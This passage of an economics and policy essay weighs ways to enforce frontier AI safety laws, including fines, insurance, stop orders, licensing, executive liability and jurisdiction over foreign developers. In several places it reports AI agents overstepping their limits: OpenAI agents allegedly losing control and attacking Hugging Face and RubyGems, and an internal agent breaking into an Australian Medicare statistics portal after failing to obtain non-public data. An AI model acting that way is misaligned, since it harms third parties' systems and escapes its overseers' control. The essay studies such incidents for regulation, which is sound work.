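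California is asking OpenAI to surrender any profits it made from the alleged violations and to pay penalties, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The amount surrendered grows with the gain, but surrendering profits cannot deter by itself, because a company that loses its profit one time in four still keeps it the other three times.

### Counting violations and days

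How much a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation adds up to depends on what the court counts as one violation. Xinhua reports that California wants the penalty for each violation by each defendant, and the state's suit names two, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted only the 80 or so times that OpenAI allegedly lost control of its agents, the two together would owe at most about $400,000. If it counted each of the roughly 17,600 hostile actions against Hugging Face, the maximum would be about $88 million. If it counted each customer who read a misleading safety claim, and a million had, the maximum would be $5 billion.

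California's courts have accepted very large counts of violations before. In 2020 a judge found that Johnson & Johnson had misled doctors and patients about the risks of its pelvic mesh implants. The judge counted about 275,000 violations of the Unfair Competition Law and a similar law on advertising, most of them individual marketing communications, and imposed a penalty of $1,250 for each, or $344 million in total. An appeals court removed some of the violations for lack of evidence but upheld a penalty of about $302 million.

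A court would have to find about 800,000 violations of the Unfair Competition Law by one defendant, or 2,000 violations of SB 53, to reach the $2 billion needed to deter B. A court in New York or Illinois would have to find 668, because later violations carry larger fines. SB 53 does not specify whether a company that ignores its own framework for a year has committed one violation or 365. If each day counted as a violation, the maximum fine would be $365 million and B's expected fine about $91 million.

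Daily penalties are common in the federal proposals. Mills gives two versions of the penalty in the Schatz–Warner bill. If the limit applies to each violation, 22 violations that each lasted a year would bring fines of just over $2 billion. If it covers all of a company's violations together, B would owe at most $91 million a year.

An earlier Warner bill would fine developers at least $100,000 for each day an unregistered model remained available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal propose fining developers at least $1 million a day if they refuse to take part in a federal evaluation programme or release a model without complying. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* says this is high enough "to bite even the sector's largest companies".

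A fine of $1 million a day comes to $365 million a year, which would still leave B ahead if it could save $500 million. But a company can hardly hide that it skipped a government evaluation, so B would almost certainly be caught, and skipping one evaluation would probably save it much less than dropping its whole safety programme. If so, $1 million a day could well be enough to deter it.

New York can charge a much smaller penalty, $1,000 a day plus the fees owed, to a large developer that operates there without filing a disclosure statement. Filing costs little, and the state will publish a list of the companies that have filed, so even this penalty gives a company good reason to comply.

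Daily fines can discourage late confessions, however. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a House bill, would give developers seven days to report an incident and fine them up to $2 million for failing to do so, with each further day a separate offence (PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act*). A developer that came forward after six months could owe about $360 million, so it might stay quiet and hope the incident is never discovered. Congress could avoid this by capping the total fine for a company that reports before anyone else does.

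### When a company cannot pay

Fines work worst against the disasters that frontier AI laws are mainly meant to prevent, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Shavell found the same weakness in lawsuits. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), he showed that a company has no financial reason to care about any damage beyond what it can pay.

Suppose a developer worth $50 billion could spend $200 million to remove a one in 1,000 chance of a $500 billion disaster. The precaution is worth buying because it prevents $500 million of expected harm. But the developer can lose only $50 billion, so its own expected loss is $50 million, and it expects to save money by doing nothing. Raising the penalty to $5 trillion would not change its incentive, since it could still lose only $50 billion. A large enough catastrophe might also leave no court to collect that amount.

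Regulators can avoid part of the problem by fining companies for skipping the precaution, before anything goes wrong. B earns $10 billion a year and could probably pay a $2 billion fine. But if the detection probability were one in 100, the required fine would be $50 billion, and B might go bankrupt before it had paid. A government can deter a wealthy company through either better detection or larger fines, but it needs better detection to deter a company short of money.

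Owners can also create the problem deliberately by moving dangerous work into a subsidiary with few assets. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins found in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990) that small firms had multiplied in American industries that exposed workers to dangerous substances, apparently to protect large companies' assets from lawsuits. New York and California count a developer's affiliates when deciding whether it is large enough to have the full set of duties. To stop owners from avoiding fines this way, legislators would also have to make the parent company responsible for paying them.

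#### Insurance

One remedy is to require developers to insure against harm to others. American nuclear operators must buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator has to contribute, which brings the total cover to roughly $16 billion. AI developers could set up a similar pool, which would give each a financial reason to worry about the others' carelessness.

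The cover required by such schemes is too small for the worst cases. Japan required the owner of the Fukushima nuclear plant to have ¥120 billion of cover. Compensation for the 2011 accident has passed ¥10 trillion, and the government had to rescue the company and take control of it.

Insurance makes companies more careful only if the insurer checks their precautions. Shavell showed in a 2005 paper that compulsory insurance can make companies less careful if the insurer cannot observe those precautions, because the insurer pays for their mistakes. An AI insurer would need to inspect a developer's tests and security, and it would have almost no record of past disasters from which to calculate a premium.

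Insurance should cover victims' claims but not the fine, or the fine would lose its effect. California already forbids insurers to pay penalties that the attorney general wins under the Unfair Competition Law.

There is good evidence from oil and gas that such requirements can work. Texas made producers post a bond or similar financial security against environmental damage. Judson Boomhower found in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) that this drove some small producers out of business and improved the environmental record of those that stayed. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records. However, insurers cannot price the risk of a new AI model as they can the familiar risk of an oil well.

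#### Required capital

Governments could also make each developer keep enough money to pay a fine, either as minimum capital or as a deposit with the state. If Lab B had to deposit $2 billion that could have earned five percentage points more elsewhere, the deposit would cost it $100 million a year. Lab A would pay the same amount despite being careful, unless the regulator asked for less from companies with a good record. A deposit of that size would also exclude some small developers that are safe.

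Gabriel Weil proposes a different approach in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which is to let courts award punitive damages when an AI system does limited harm in a way that could easily have become a catastrophe. The developer would pay for the larger risk while it still had money. This depends on a smaller accident happening first, and on a jury's ability to estimate how much worse it could have been.

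### The case against very large fines

A fine large enough to deter B could also frighten A. Even a careful developer can misread a rule or face a false accusation. If A has a 2% chance each year of an undeserved penalty, a $2 billion fine costs it an average of $40 million a year, but a $20 billion fine costs it $400 million, twice its safety budget. A might then withdraw a useful product or hire lawyers instead of engineers. The EU reduces this danger by fining only companies that acted intentionally or negligently.

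Large fines for every offence can also make serious breaches more attractive. George Stigler pointed out in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970) that an offender who already faces the maximum penalty can't be punished more for doing something worse. If the fine for a late report were the same as for skipping every safety test, a developer that had missed the reporting deadline would face no extra fine for skipping the tests too.

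Companies may respond to a large fine by hiding their breaches better. Suppose B could spend $50 million to cut the chance of detection from one in four to one in ten. A $2 billion fine would then cost it $200 million on average, or $250 million including the cost of hiding, which is still less than the $500 million it would gain. The fine would have to exceed $4.5 billion to deter it. Lower penalties for companies that report themselves can partly counteract this, but they don't help with a company that has already decided to hide.

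Frazier's complaint that fixed fines weigh most on small developers applies less to fines set by Becker's rule, because small developers usually gain less from a breach. If a small developer saved $20 million by skipping its tests, a fine just above $80 million would be enough to deter it, though that could still be more money than it had.

Officials and judges may also hesitate to impose a penalty they think is too harsh. James Andreoni argued in *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines* (1991) that courts demand stronger evidence as the penalty rises, so a larger fine lowers the chance that a guilty company pays anything. American prosecutors became warier of harsh penalties after 2002, when a criminal conviction put the accounting firm Arthur Andersen out of business and tens of thousands of people lost their jobs. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later,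 too late to save the firm. A government that relies on a frontier developer for its defence systems would have even more reason to avoid a penalty that could ruin the company.

The US Constitution also forbids excessive fines, which the Supreme Court has interpreted as fines grossly disproportionate to the offence. B's lawyers could argue that a $2 billion penalty for a $500 million gain makes B pay for companies that were not caught. This accurately describes Becker's rule, and a court might find it unfair. Better detection would weaken the objection, because the fine could then be closer to the gain.

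### Whether fines change what companies do

Studies of pollution suggest that fines can work well when companies notice them. In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005), Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward studied American pulp and paper mills. In the year after a state fined one mill for water pollution, violations across the state fell by about two thirds. Most of the improvement came from other mills, which had apparently learned that the regulator was serious about enforcement. Warnings and other non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect.

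The mills' regulators already received regular pollution readings, so a plant that exceeded its limit could expect them to know. AI regulators rarely get such regular information about developers' compliance. But there are so few frontier developers that all of them would hear about a fine.

Bad publicity can add to the loss from a fine, but how much it adds depends on who was harmed. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), by Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin, found that companies caught misstating their accounts lost over seven times as much through damaged reputations as through legal penalties. When Karpoff and two other colleagues studied environmental violations in 2005, they found that companies' market value fell by about as much as the legal penalty, with no sign of a further loss. Investors punish a company that has lied to them, but seem much less concerned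 about harm to strangers. If AI developers are similar, damage to reputation cannot be relied on to make up for a small fine when the likely victims are the public.

A small fine may even do harm. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini described an experiment at ten Israeli day-care centres, six of which began to fine parents who collected their children late. Late collections at those six roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents seem to have stopped feeling guilty once they could pay. Companies may not respond as parents did, but a developer that follows its framework out of a sense of duty could come to see SB 53's $1 million fine as the price of ignoring it.

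The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the closest precedent for the AI Act's fines. Since May 2018 it has allowed penalties of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. By early 2026 regulators had imposed about €7 billion in fines.

Websites reacted to the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, before regulators had imposed any large fines. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg followed more than 27,000 sites. The number of outside technology companies receiving visitors' data from these sites fell by about 15% when the law took effect, but returned to its old level by the end of 2018. The first large fine, €50 million for Google, came in January 2019. Companies may have taken the threat seriously until they saw how slowly regulators acted.

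The data also support the worry about smaller firms. Johnson and colleagues found that the market for these services became more concentrated because websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than to drop Google. Rebecca Janßen and three colleagues estimated in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022) that the law drove about a third of the apps out of Google's store and halved the number of new ones. Compliance costs probably explain much of this, so these findings don't measure the effect of fines alone.

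Most breaches of the GDPR go unpunished. Noyb, an Austrian privacy group that brings many complaints, calculated in 2025 that only 1.3% of cases before data protection authorities had ended in a fine. Some of those cases were surely trivial or unfounded, but a company that expected such odds would not much fear the maximum fine of 4% of turnover.

Meta has paid or contested several of the largest penalties. In May 2023 Ireland's regulator fined it a record €1.2 billion, around 1% of its annual revenue, for sending Europeans' data to the United States, and ordered it to suspend the transfers within about five months. The transfers never stopped, because in July the EU approved a new agreement with the United States that made them legal again.

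The regulator had also fined Meta €390 million that January over the legal basis for its personalised advertising. Meta switched to a different legal justification and kept showing the advertisements. In August Norway's regulator, which had banned the practice, began fining Meta a million kroner a day, or about $100,000. Meta said it would ask users for consent but did not start until November, days after European regulators decided to extend the Norwegian ban to the whole European Economic Area. The ban was not the only pressure on Meta, because a July ruling by the Court of Justice had already weakened its legal position, but the ban threatened Meta's European advertising revenue far more than a fine of $100,000 a day did.

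## Stop orders, licences and personal liability

A company can lose sales, as Meta feared in Norway, even if it can't pay a fine. Licences and personal liability for executives don't depend on the company's ability to pay either.

### What a year's exclusion would cost

Suppose Lab B earns a fifth of its $10 billion revenue in a market where it breaks the safety rules. If the regulator there excludes it for a year, B loses $2 billion of sales. If the chance of exclusion is one in four, the expected loss is $500 million, which equals what B gains each year by skipping its safety programme. The expected loss from the EU's maximum fine was $75 million.

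Lost sales overstate the damage, because B no longer pays to serve those customers. If B loses 40 cents of profit on each dollar of lost sales, as in the earlier example of expulsion from an association, a year's exclusion costs it $800 million, or $200 million in expectation. The exclusion would then have to last two and a half years to match the gain. But customers who switch to Lab A may never come back.

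Exclusion is also a weaker threat when the market is small. If B earned only 2% of its revenue there, a year's exclusion would cost it at most $200 million in sales, and B might simply leave.

### The EU's power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model

The EU already has a power of this kind over general-purpose models. *Article 88, EU AI Act* reserves it to the Commission, so a developer does not have to deal with a different regulator in each member country. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93* lists three measures that the Commission may request "where necessary and appropriate":

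1. **Corrective measures.** The developer must do what it takes to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover technical documents, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU.
2. **Risk mitigation.** The developer must reduce a systemic risk. The Commission can ask for this only if its own evaluation of the model has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about such a risk across the EU.
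3. **Restriction, withdrawal or recall.** The developer must limit the model's availability, stop supplying it, or take it back from those who already have it.

The duties to test dangerous models and report serious incidents are in Article 55, which the first measure does not mention. The Commission apparently has to use one of the other two measures to order changes to testing or reporting.

Article 93 sets no separate test for a recall, so read literally, it would let the Commission go straight to a recall without evaluating the model. But EU law requires official measures to be proportionate, so the Commission would have to explain to a court why a milder step was not enough. A recall also can't retrieve copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

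The AI Act gives developers procedural rights taken from the EU's rules on unsafe products, according to the recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*. Under those rules, the authority must state its exact grounds and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond. In an urgent case, it can act first and hear the company afterwards. The developer can also challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

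Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this with EU competition cases, in which companies often promise to change their behaviour and the Commission never rules on whether they broke the law. Accepting such an offer is quicker than litigation, but Christoph warns that if the Commission accepts vague assurances, other developers will conclude that these are enough.

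A developer that ignores a request under Article 93 faces a fine, which brings back the problem that stop orders are meant to solve. B would lose $800 million of profit if it obeyed an order to leave the European market for a year, but would risk a fine of up to $300 million if it defied the order. If the fine were its only loss, B would do better to keep selling. However, the Commission could fine it again if it persisted, and many European businesses would be reluctant to use a model that the Commission had ordered off the market.

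On 11 September 2026, after a series of incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was time for developers to "get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with particular incidents. The day before Regnier's statement, the EU's cybersecurity agency had gained access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for its own tests.

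On the day Regnier spoke, researchers revealed that in May OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, which distributes software packages. A Commission spokesperson later confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The Act requires reports of "serious" incidents but leaves some doubt about how serious they must be. A missing report might justify a fine, but would be weak grounds for withdrawing a model from all its users in Europe.

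### Four American proposals

Congress has not passed an equivalent law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published at the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, but outlines a law with outside testing, evaluators inside the labs, and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. His proposal would also give the government a very broad power. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that the government could block a training run inside a company as well as a public release whenever a model's abilities had outrun its safeguards, even if no disaster was imminent.

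Six weeks earlier, Politico had published a much more cautious draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it showed a foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophe from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The catastrophe would have to be on the scale set by SB 53, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

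The main rival is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House of Representatives in July. It is still in committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes a new under secretary in the Commerce Department who would write the detailed rules and license outside auditors. PolicyRisk adds that the Commerce Secretary could suspend or limit a model in an emergency.

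The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would outlaw AI far more capable than people and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would pause advanced AI development in the meantime. The libertarian magazine Reason objected in November that the ban would criminalise AI that people already use. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

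| Proposal | Who decides | On what evidence | How fast | What a defiant developer faces | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's outline | A government agency | Tests showing dangerous abilities without matching safeguards | After a defined administrative process | No penalty mentioned | Parekh |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | Proof of an imminent catastrophic risk | Evaluators report within 72 hours of finishing their assessment, then the case goes to court | Contempt of court | Bot Mutiny; Hashim |
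| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary | An imminent catastrophic risk | By emergency order | Up to $10 million and possible prosecution | PolicyRisk |
| Sanders–Casar ban | Congress, in the law itself | The system has a banned trait | Once the law takes effect | Prosecution, on Reason's reading | Reason |

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft set the same threshold for a catastrophe and differ mainly in who has to act first. The Secretary can issue a stop order under the FRONTIER Act, whereas the draft requires the department to persuade a judge, who gives the department's opinion no special weight. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that the judge must also consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not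 require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model in use.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that a power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse, so the courts should apply a real standard. The company has reason to worry. An order in June led it to withdraw two models, and a president could threaten another like it to punish a developer for something unrelated to safety. Cimino also compared the draft with the law on urgent dangers at work, under which officials ask a court to act quickly.

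Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answers that workplace accidents are ordinary dangers, while some mistakes with frontier AI could be permanent. Mowshowitz wants the government to take the model down first and argue afterwards, through a formal procedure that the developer can quickly challenge.

A rough calculation supports Mowshowitz on the timing. Lab B takes in about $27 million a day, so a mistaken two-week suspension would cost it about $380 million in sales. If the model could cause an accident that costs other people $300 billion, as in the earlier example, the suspension is worth the lost sales whenever the chance of an accident in those two weeks is above about one in 800. A judge looking for an imminent risk would probably require a much higher chance.

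The calculation leaves out the harm to customers who depend on the model, and officials who want to stop a company can always justify it by assuming a large enough accident. A short time limit would reduce the risk of abuse. The workplace safety law that Cimino mentioned lets a judge issue an order without hearing from the employer, but that order lasts at most five days. An AI law could let officials suspend a model for a week or two and require a judge's approval to extend the suspension.

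The penalties for defying an order also need to be strong. If $10 million is the total penalty under the FRONTIER Act for ignoring an emergency order, B could cover it with about nine hours' revenue, so deterrence would depend mostly on the threat of prosecution. A company that defies a court, by contrast, is in contempt, and the judge can keep raising the fines or jail the people responsible until it obeys. Anthropic's draft might therefore make companies more likely to obey an order, although it makes orders harder to get.

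The developer must also be technically able to obey a stop order. A bipartisan bill sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu would require AI companies to have a "kill switch" and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

### The charge of regulatory capture

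*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic for Amodei's November proposals. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, the Trump adviser, had called the plan "regulatory capture", the term for companies shaping regulation to serve themselves instead of the public.

The charge has some basis. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators inside the company, and Parekh reports that it has its own 14-day version of the proposed speed limit. If Congress required what Anthropic already does, Anthropic would have to change less than its rivals.

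But that is true whenever a careful company asks for a law against carelessness. A more useful question is whether the law would restrain the company that proposed it. Under Amodei's outline, an agency could stop Anthropic's training runs, and a leading developer would probably reach the capability thresholds before most of its rivals. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and says that complying with the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits, whereas a company trying to protect itself would normally ask for the opposite on both points.

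The charge fits the October draft better. It would override state laws on frontier AI and stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the labs could pay them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects evaluators to compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. Cimino has since said that Anthropic will revise the wording on state laws, and that the standard for blocking a model "can't be so high that the power never gets used".

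### Licences

Officials have to notice a danger before they can issue a stop order, whereas a licensing law makes the developer wait for their approval. Parekh thinks Amodei's outline comes close to a "license to train".

A licence also makes some breaches much easier to prove, because an official who finds an unlicensed model on sale needs no further evidence. B would almost certainly be caught, so a much smaller fine would deter it. Unlicensed training inside a company would be harder to detect than an unlicensed product.

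The bill that comes closest to licensing frontier models is Hawley and Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which carries fines of $1 million a day. The Department of Energy would run its evaluation programme, which Biometric Update describes as approval before a product reaches the market, and would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system. The FRONTIER Act would license auditors rather than developers, so an auditor that was too lenient could presumably be put out of business.

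Licensing medicines has both benefits and drawbacks. In 1960 an American company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide. At the time, a new drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. Frances Kelsey, the official handling the application, kept asking for better evidence of safety, which restarted the 60-day period each time. In other countries, thalidomide caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children. Congress responded in 1962 by ending automatic approval and requiring companies to prove that new drugs worked.

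The economist Sam Peltzman found in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that the number of new drugs then fell by more than half, with little sign that the remaining ones were better, and he blamed the law. Henry Grabowski and two colleagues later compared the United States with Britain, which had not passed the same law, and found that the productivity of drug research had fallen in both countries, but further in America. The law therefore probably explains only part of the decline.

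A licensing system for AI would impose a similar delay on both A and B, and models already on sale would face less competition during it. These drawbacks might be worth accepting to avoid a disaster. But Kelsey could ask for trials and wait for the results, whereas nobody yet has a test that reliably shows a frontier model is safe.

### Liability of executives

When a regulator fines a company, the shareholders pay. The executive who approved a risky launch may keep the resulting bonus and may have left by the time the fine arrives. Even when the company cannot pay, its executives can lose their own money, their right to run a company or their freedom.

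There is good evidence from banking that personal liability makes managers more careful. *For Richer, for Poorer* (2021), by Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran, studies New England banks from 1867 to 1880, when bankers could lose personal wealth if their bank failed. New laws protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only for couples who married after the change, so otherwise similar bankers had different amounts at stake depending on their wedding dates. Banks run by the better-protected men borrowed more heavily, broke lending rules more often and lost more in the depression that began in 1873.

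Executives can also respond by finding a legal way to do much the same thing. Since 2002 the Sarbanes–Oxley Act has required the heads of listed American companies to certify their accounts personally, with up to 20 years in prison for a wilfully false certificate. Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys found in a 2008 paper that companies then manipulated their accounting estimates less but relied more on real business decisions, such as cutting research or offering discounts, to reach their profit targets. The Act also changed the rules for auditors, so the shift cannot be attributed to personal certification alone.

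An AI law could similarly require a named executive to sign each risk assessment. An executive who had to certify that the tests took place might order easier ones, so an outside auditor would still need to check the tests. If the law punished only executives who knew about a danger, some would prefer not to be told, so it would work better if it also punished those who failed to make reasonable enquiries.

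The person who signs should have the power to stop a launch. If the law made the head of safety liable while the chief executive could overrule them, few careful people would want the job.

### Escalating sanctions

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite explained how a regulator can combine mild and severe sanctions. Officials begin with persuasion, then move through warnings, fines and prosecution to suspending or revoking a company's licence. They move to a harsher sanction only when the company refuses to cooperate, and return to milder ones when it starts cooperating.

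Under this approach, Lab A might get only a phone call and a deadline after an honest mistake. If Lab B ignored the same call, it would get a warning and then a fine, and after that the regulator might stop it from releasing new models. B has a reason to cooperate early because it can see what comes next. The EU's dialogue, mitigation and recall powers fit this pattern quite well. SB 53 by itself provides few options between doing nothing and a penalty of up to $1 million, and none more severe than that penalty.

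The most severe sanctions are the weak point of the ladder. Ayres and Braithwaite warned that a regulator with only a drastic sanction will rarely dare to use it, and companies know this. Suppose a full withdrawal would cost B $2 billion, but the regulator would order it in only one case in ten. With a one in four chance of detection, the expected loss is $50 million. A ban on selling agents that work unattended might cost B only $400 million. If the regulator would impose that ban nine times in ten, the expected loss at the same chance of detection is $90 million, so the smaller sanction deters more.

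The Commission has several reasons to hesitate over a recall. European companies and public bodies build services on American models, which they would have to replace. Washington might also retaliate. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that after the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google this summer, Trump threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price". A recall would also probably lead to a long court case against a much richer opponent, and the AI Office had 145 staff in July, of whom 38 worked on AI safety.

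The threat of withdrawing a model is more believable when customers can switch to another developer. If A and B sell similar models, the Commission can withdraw B's and Europe's hospitals and software companies can use A's instead. A also has a strong incentive to help them switch. The Commission would find it much harder to withdraw both models at once, or to act against a developer whose model nobody else can match.

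## Legal grounds for covering a developer based elsewhere

A regulator can fine a developer or withdraw its model only if the law covers that developer. Lab C, the careless foreign lab in the earlier comparison, may have broken no rule. To make rules for C, a government needs jurisdiction to prescribe, which depends on a real connection between C and the country. Governments mostly rely on one of four connections: C acted in the country, is one of its own companies, sells there, or caused harm there by something it did elsewhere.

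### Conduct on the territory

A state may regulate what anyone does within its borders, and usually only part of the conduct needs to happen there. New York's RAISE Act uses this ground. It applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operated in whole or in part" in the state, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A model trained in Oregon could therefore fall under the Act if one research team worked on it in Manhattan. It is less clear whether a chatbot running on computers in Virginia is "operated" in New York when a New Yorker types a question, but a developer that offers the chatbot in New York would struggle to argue that it hasn't deployed it there.

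Before a large developer does any of these things in New York, it must file a disclosure statement that lists its business names, its main address, any New York offices and three contacts. A privately held company must also name everyone who owns 5% or more of it. The state would learn who is behind a foreign lab, though the contacts can apparently live anywhere. The Act doesn't cover a lab that does all its work abroad and doesn't offer its model to New Yorkers.

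California's SB 53 has no similar wording. Anyone who trains a model above the computing threshold is a frontier developer, wherever they are, so Morrison Foerster says the law "may have extraterritorial application". Read literally, the law would require a lab in Hangzhou to publish a safety framework even if the lab had never had a Californian customer.

California's SB 53 most likely covers a foreign developer that serves Californians, but not one with no link to the state. Californian courts presume that a state statute covers only conduct in California unless legislators clearly said otherwise. In *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), the state's Supreme Court refused to apply the Unfair Competition Law to overtime that non-residents had worked in other states, although Oracle had its headquarters in California.

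### Nationality and incorporation

A state may also make rules for its own citizens and companies wherever they act. A company normally has the nationality of the country where it is incorporated, even if foreigners own all its shares.

AI laws seldom rely on this ground alone, but the US Treasury's rules on investment abroad do. Since January 2025 they have forbidden "U.S. persons" to invest in Chinese companies that develop AI systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. An American fund cannot avoid the ban by investing through its London branch. A subsidiary incorporated in London would legally be a British company, so the rules also require the American parent to stop foreign companies it controls from making investments the parent could not make itself.

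Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so nationality gives governments other than the United States and China almost no power over them. Home governments do not always use the power they have. For example, China's 2023 rules on generative AI exempt companies that do not offer their service to the public in China, so the rules do not cover a Chinese developer that only exports its model.

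### Sale into the market

A company that sells products in a foreign country has to meet that country's product rules, as makers of toys and cars have done for decades. The EU's AI Act likewise covers any developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based.

"Placing on the market" means supplying the model there for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. The developer does not have to charge for the model, and can supply it through an online interface, as a download or inside its own product, such as a chatbot. A company that gives away a model to attract customers for its other services is therefore probably covered, while a university that releases one purely for research may not be.

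A developer can avoid the Act by staying out of Europe. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU and a European company builds a product on its model anyway, the European company counts as the model's provider. It takes on the developer's duties, although it may know little about how the developer trained the model. This is close to the arrangement that Laufer and colleagues warned about, in which the smaller company has to do the safety work and the larger one does none.

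#### The authorised representative

Before a developer outside the EU places a model on the market, Article 54 of the Act requires it to appoint an authorised representative, a person or company in the EU that deals with the AI Office on its behalf. The representative must:

- check that the developer has written its technical documentation and met its other duties;
- keep a copy of that documentation for ten years;
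- give the AI Office the information it asks for, and cooperate with any action the Office takes over the model.

If the representative believes that the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and immediately tell the AI Office why. The Office may therefore learn of breaches from the developer's own representative. However, a representative that depends on the developer's fees may be slow to conclude that the developer is breaking the Act, and the Act's fines for general-purpose models fall on the developer, not the representative.

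#### The exceptions for open models

The Act exempts a developer from writing the technical documentation, and a foreign developer from appointing a representative, if it releases its model under a free licence and publishes the parameters and information about the model's design and use. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Under the Commission's guidelines, developers do not qualify for the exemption if they charge for the model, forbid commercial use or require very large users to request a separate licence.

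None of this relief applies to a model with systemic risk. If Moonshot AI used more than 10^25 operations to train Kimi K3, the Act presumes that it has the same duties as OpenAI to test the model, report incidents to the AI Office and appoint a representative. Below that threshold, a foreign developer of an open-weight model can have users across Europe without having anyone there to respond to the Office.

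### Harmful effects at home

In 1926 a French steamer, the *Lotus*, hit a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight people aboard the Turkish ship. Turkey prosecuted the French officer who had been on watch. The Permanent Court of International Justice allowed this in 1927 because the officer's mistake had taken effect on the Turkish ship, which the court treated as Turkish territory. Later treaties changed the rule for collisions, but states still claim jurisdiction over conduct abroad that causes harm at home.

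Most countries that apply their laws to foreign conduct because of its effects at home do so only when the harm is serious and predictable. In a 2017 case about the chipmaker Intel, the EU's Court of Justice held that European competition law covers conduct abroad if its effects in the EU are foreseeable, immediate and substantial. Without such limits, a business decision could fall under the laws of every country it affected, however slightly.

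South Korea's AI Framework Act, in force since January 2026, covers acts abroad that affect the Korean market or users in Korea. A foreign AI company with no address there must appoint a domestic representative if it passes 1 trillion won (about $700 million) in annual revenue, 10 billion won in AI revenue, or a million daily users in Korea. The representative submits safety reports to the government, and the company is responsible if the representative breaks the law in doing so.

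The Korean duty is narrower than the EU's, which has no size threshold. A company that appoints nobody risks a fine of at most 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The effects test also may not cover a foreign lab whose agent broke into a Korean hospital's computers during an internal experiment, because the hospital would not be a user of the lab's product or, on an ordinary reading, part of the "market".

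### The Medicare breach

An incident of that kind happened in Australia early on 19 June 2026. An OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on emails and texts released to parliament, reports that this was an internal agent without the safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

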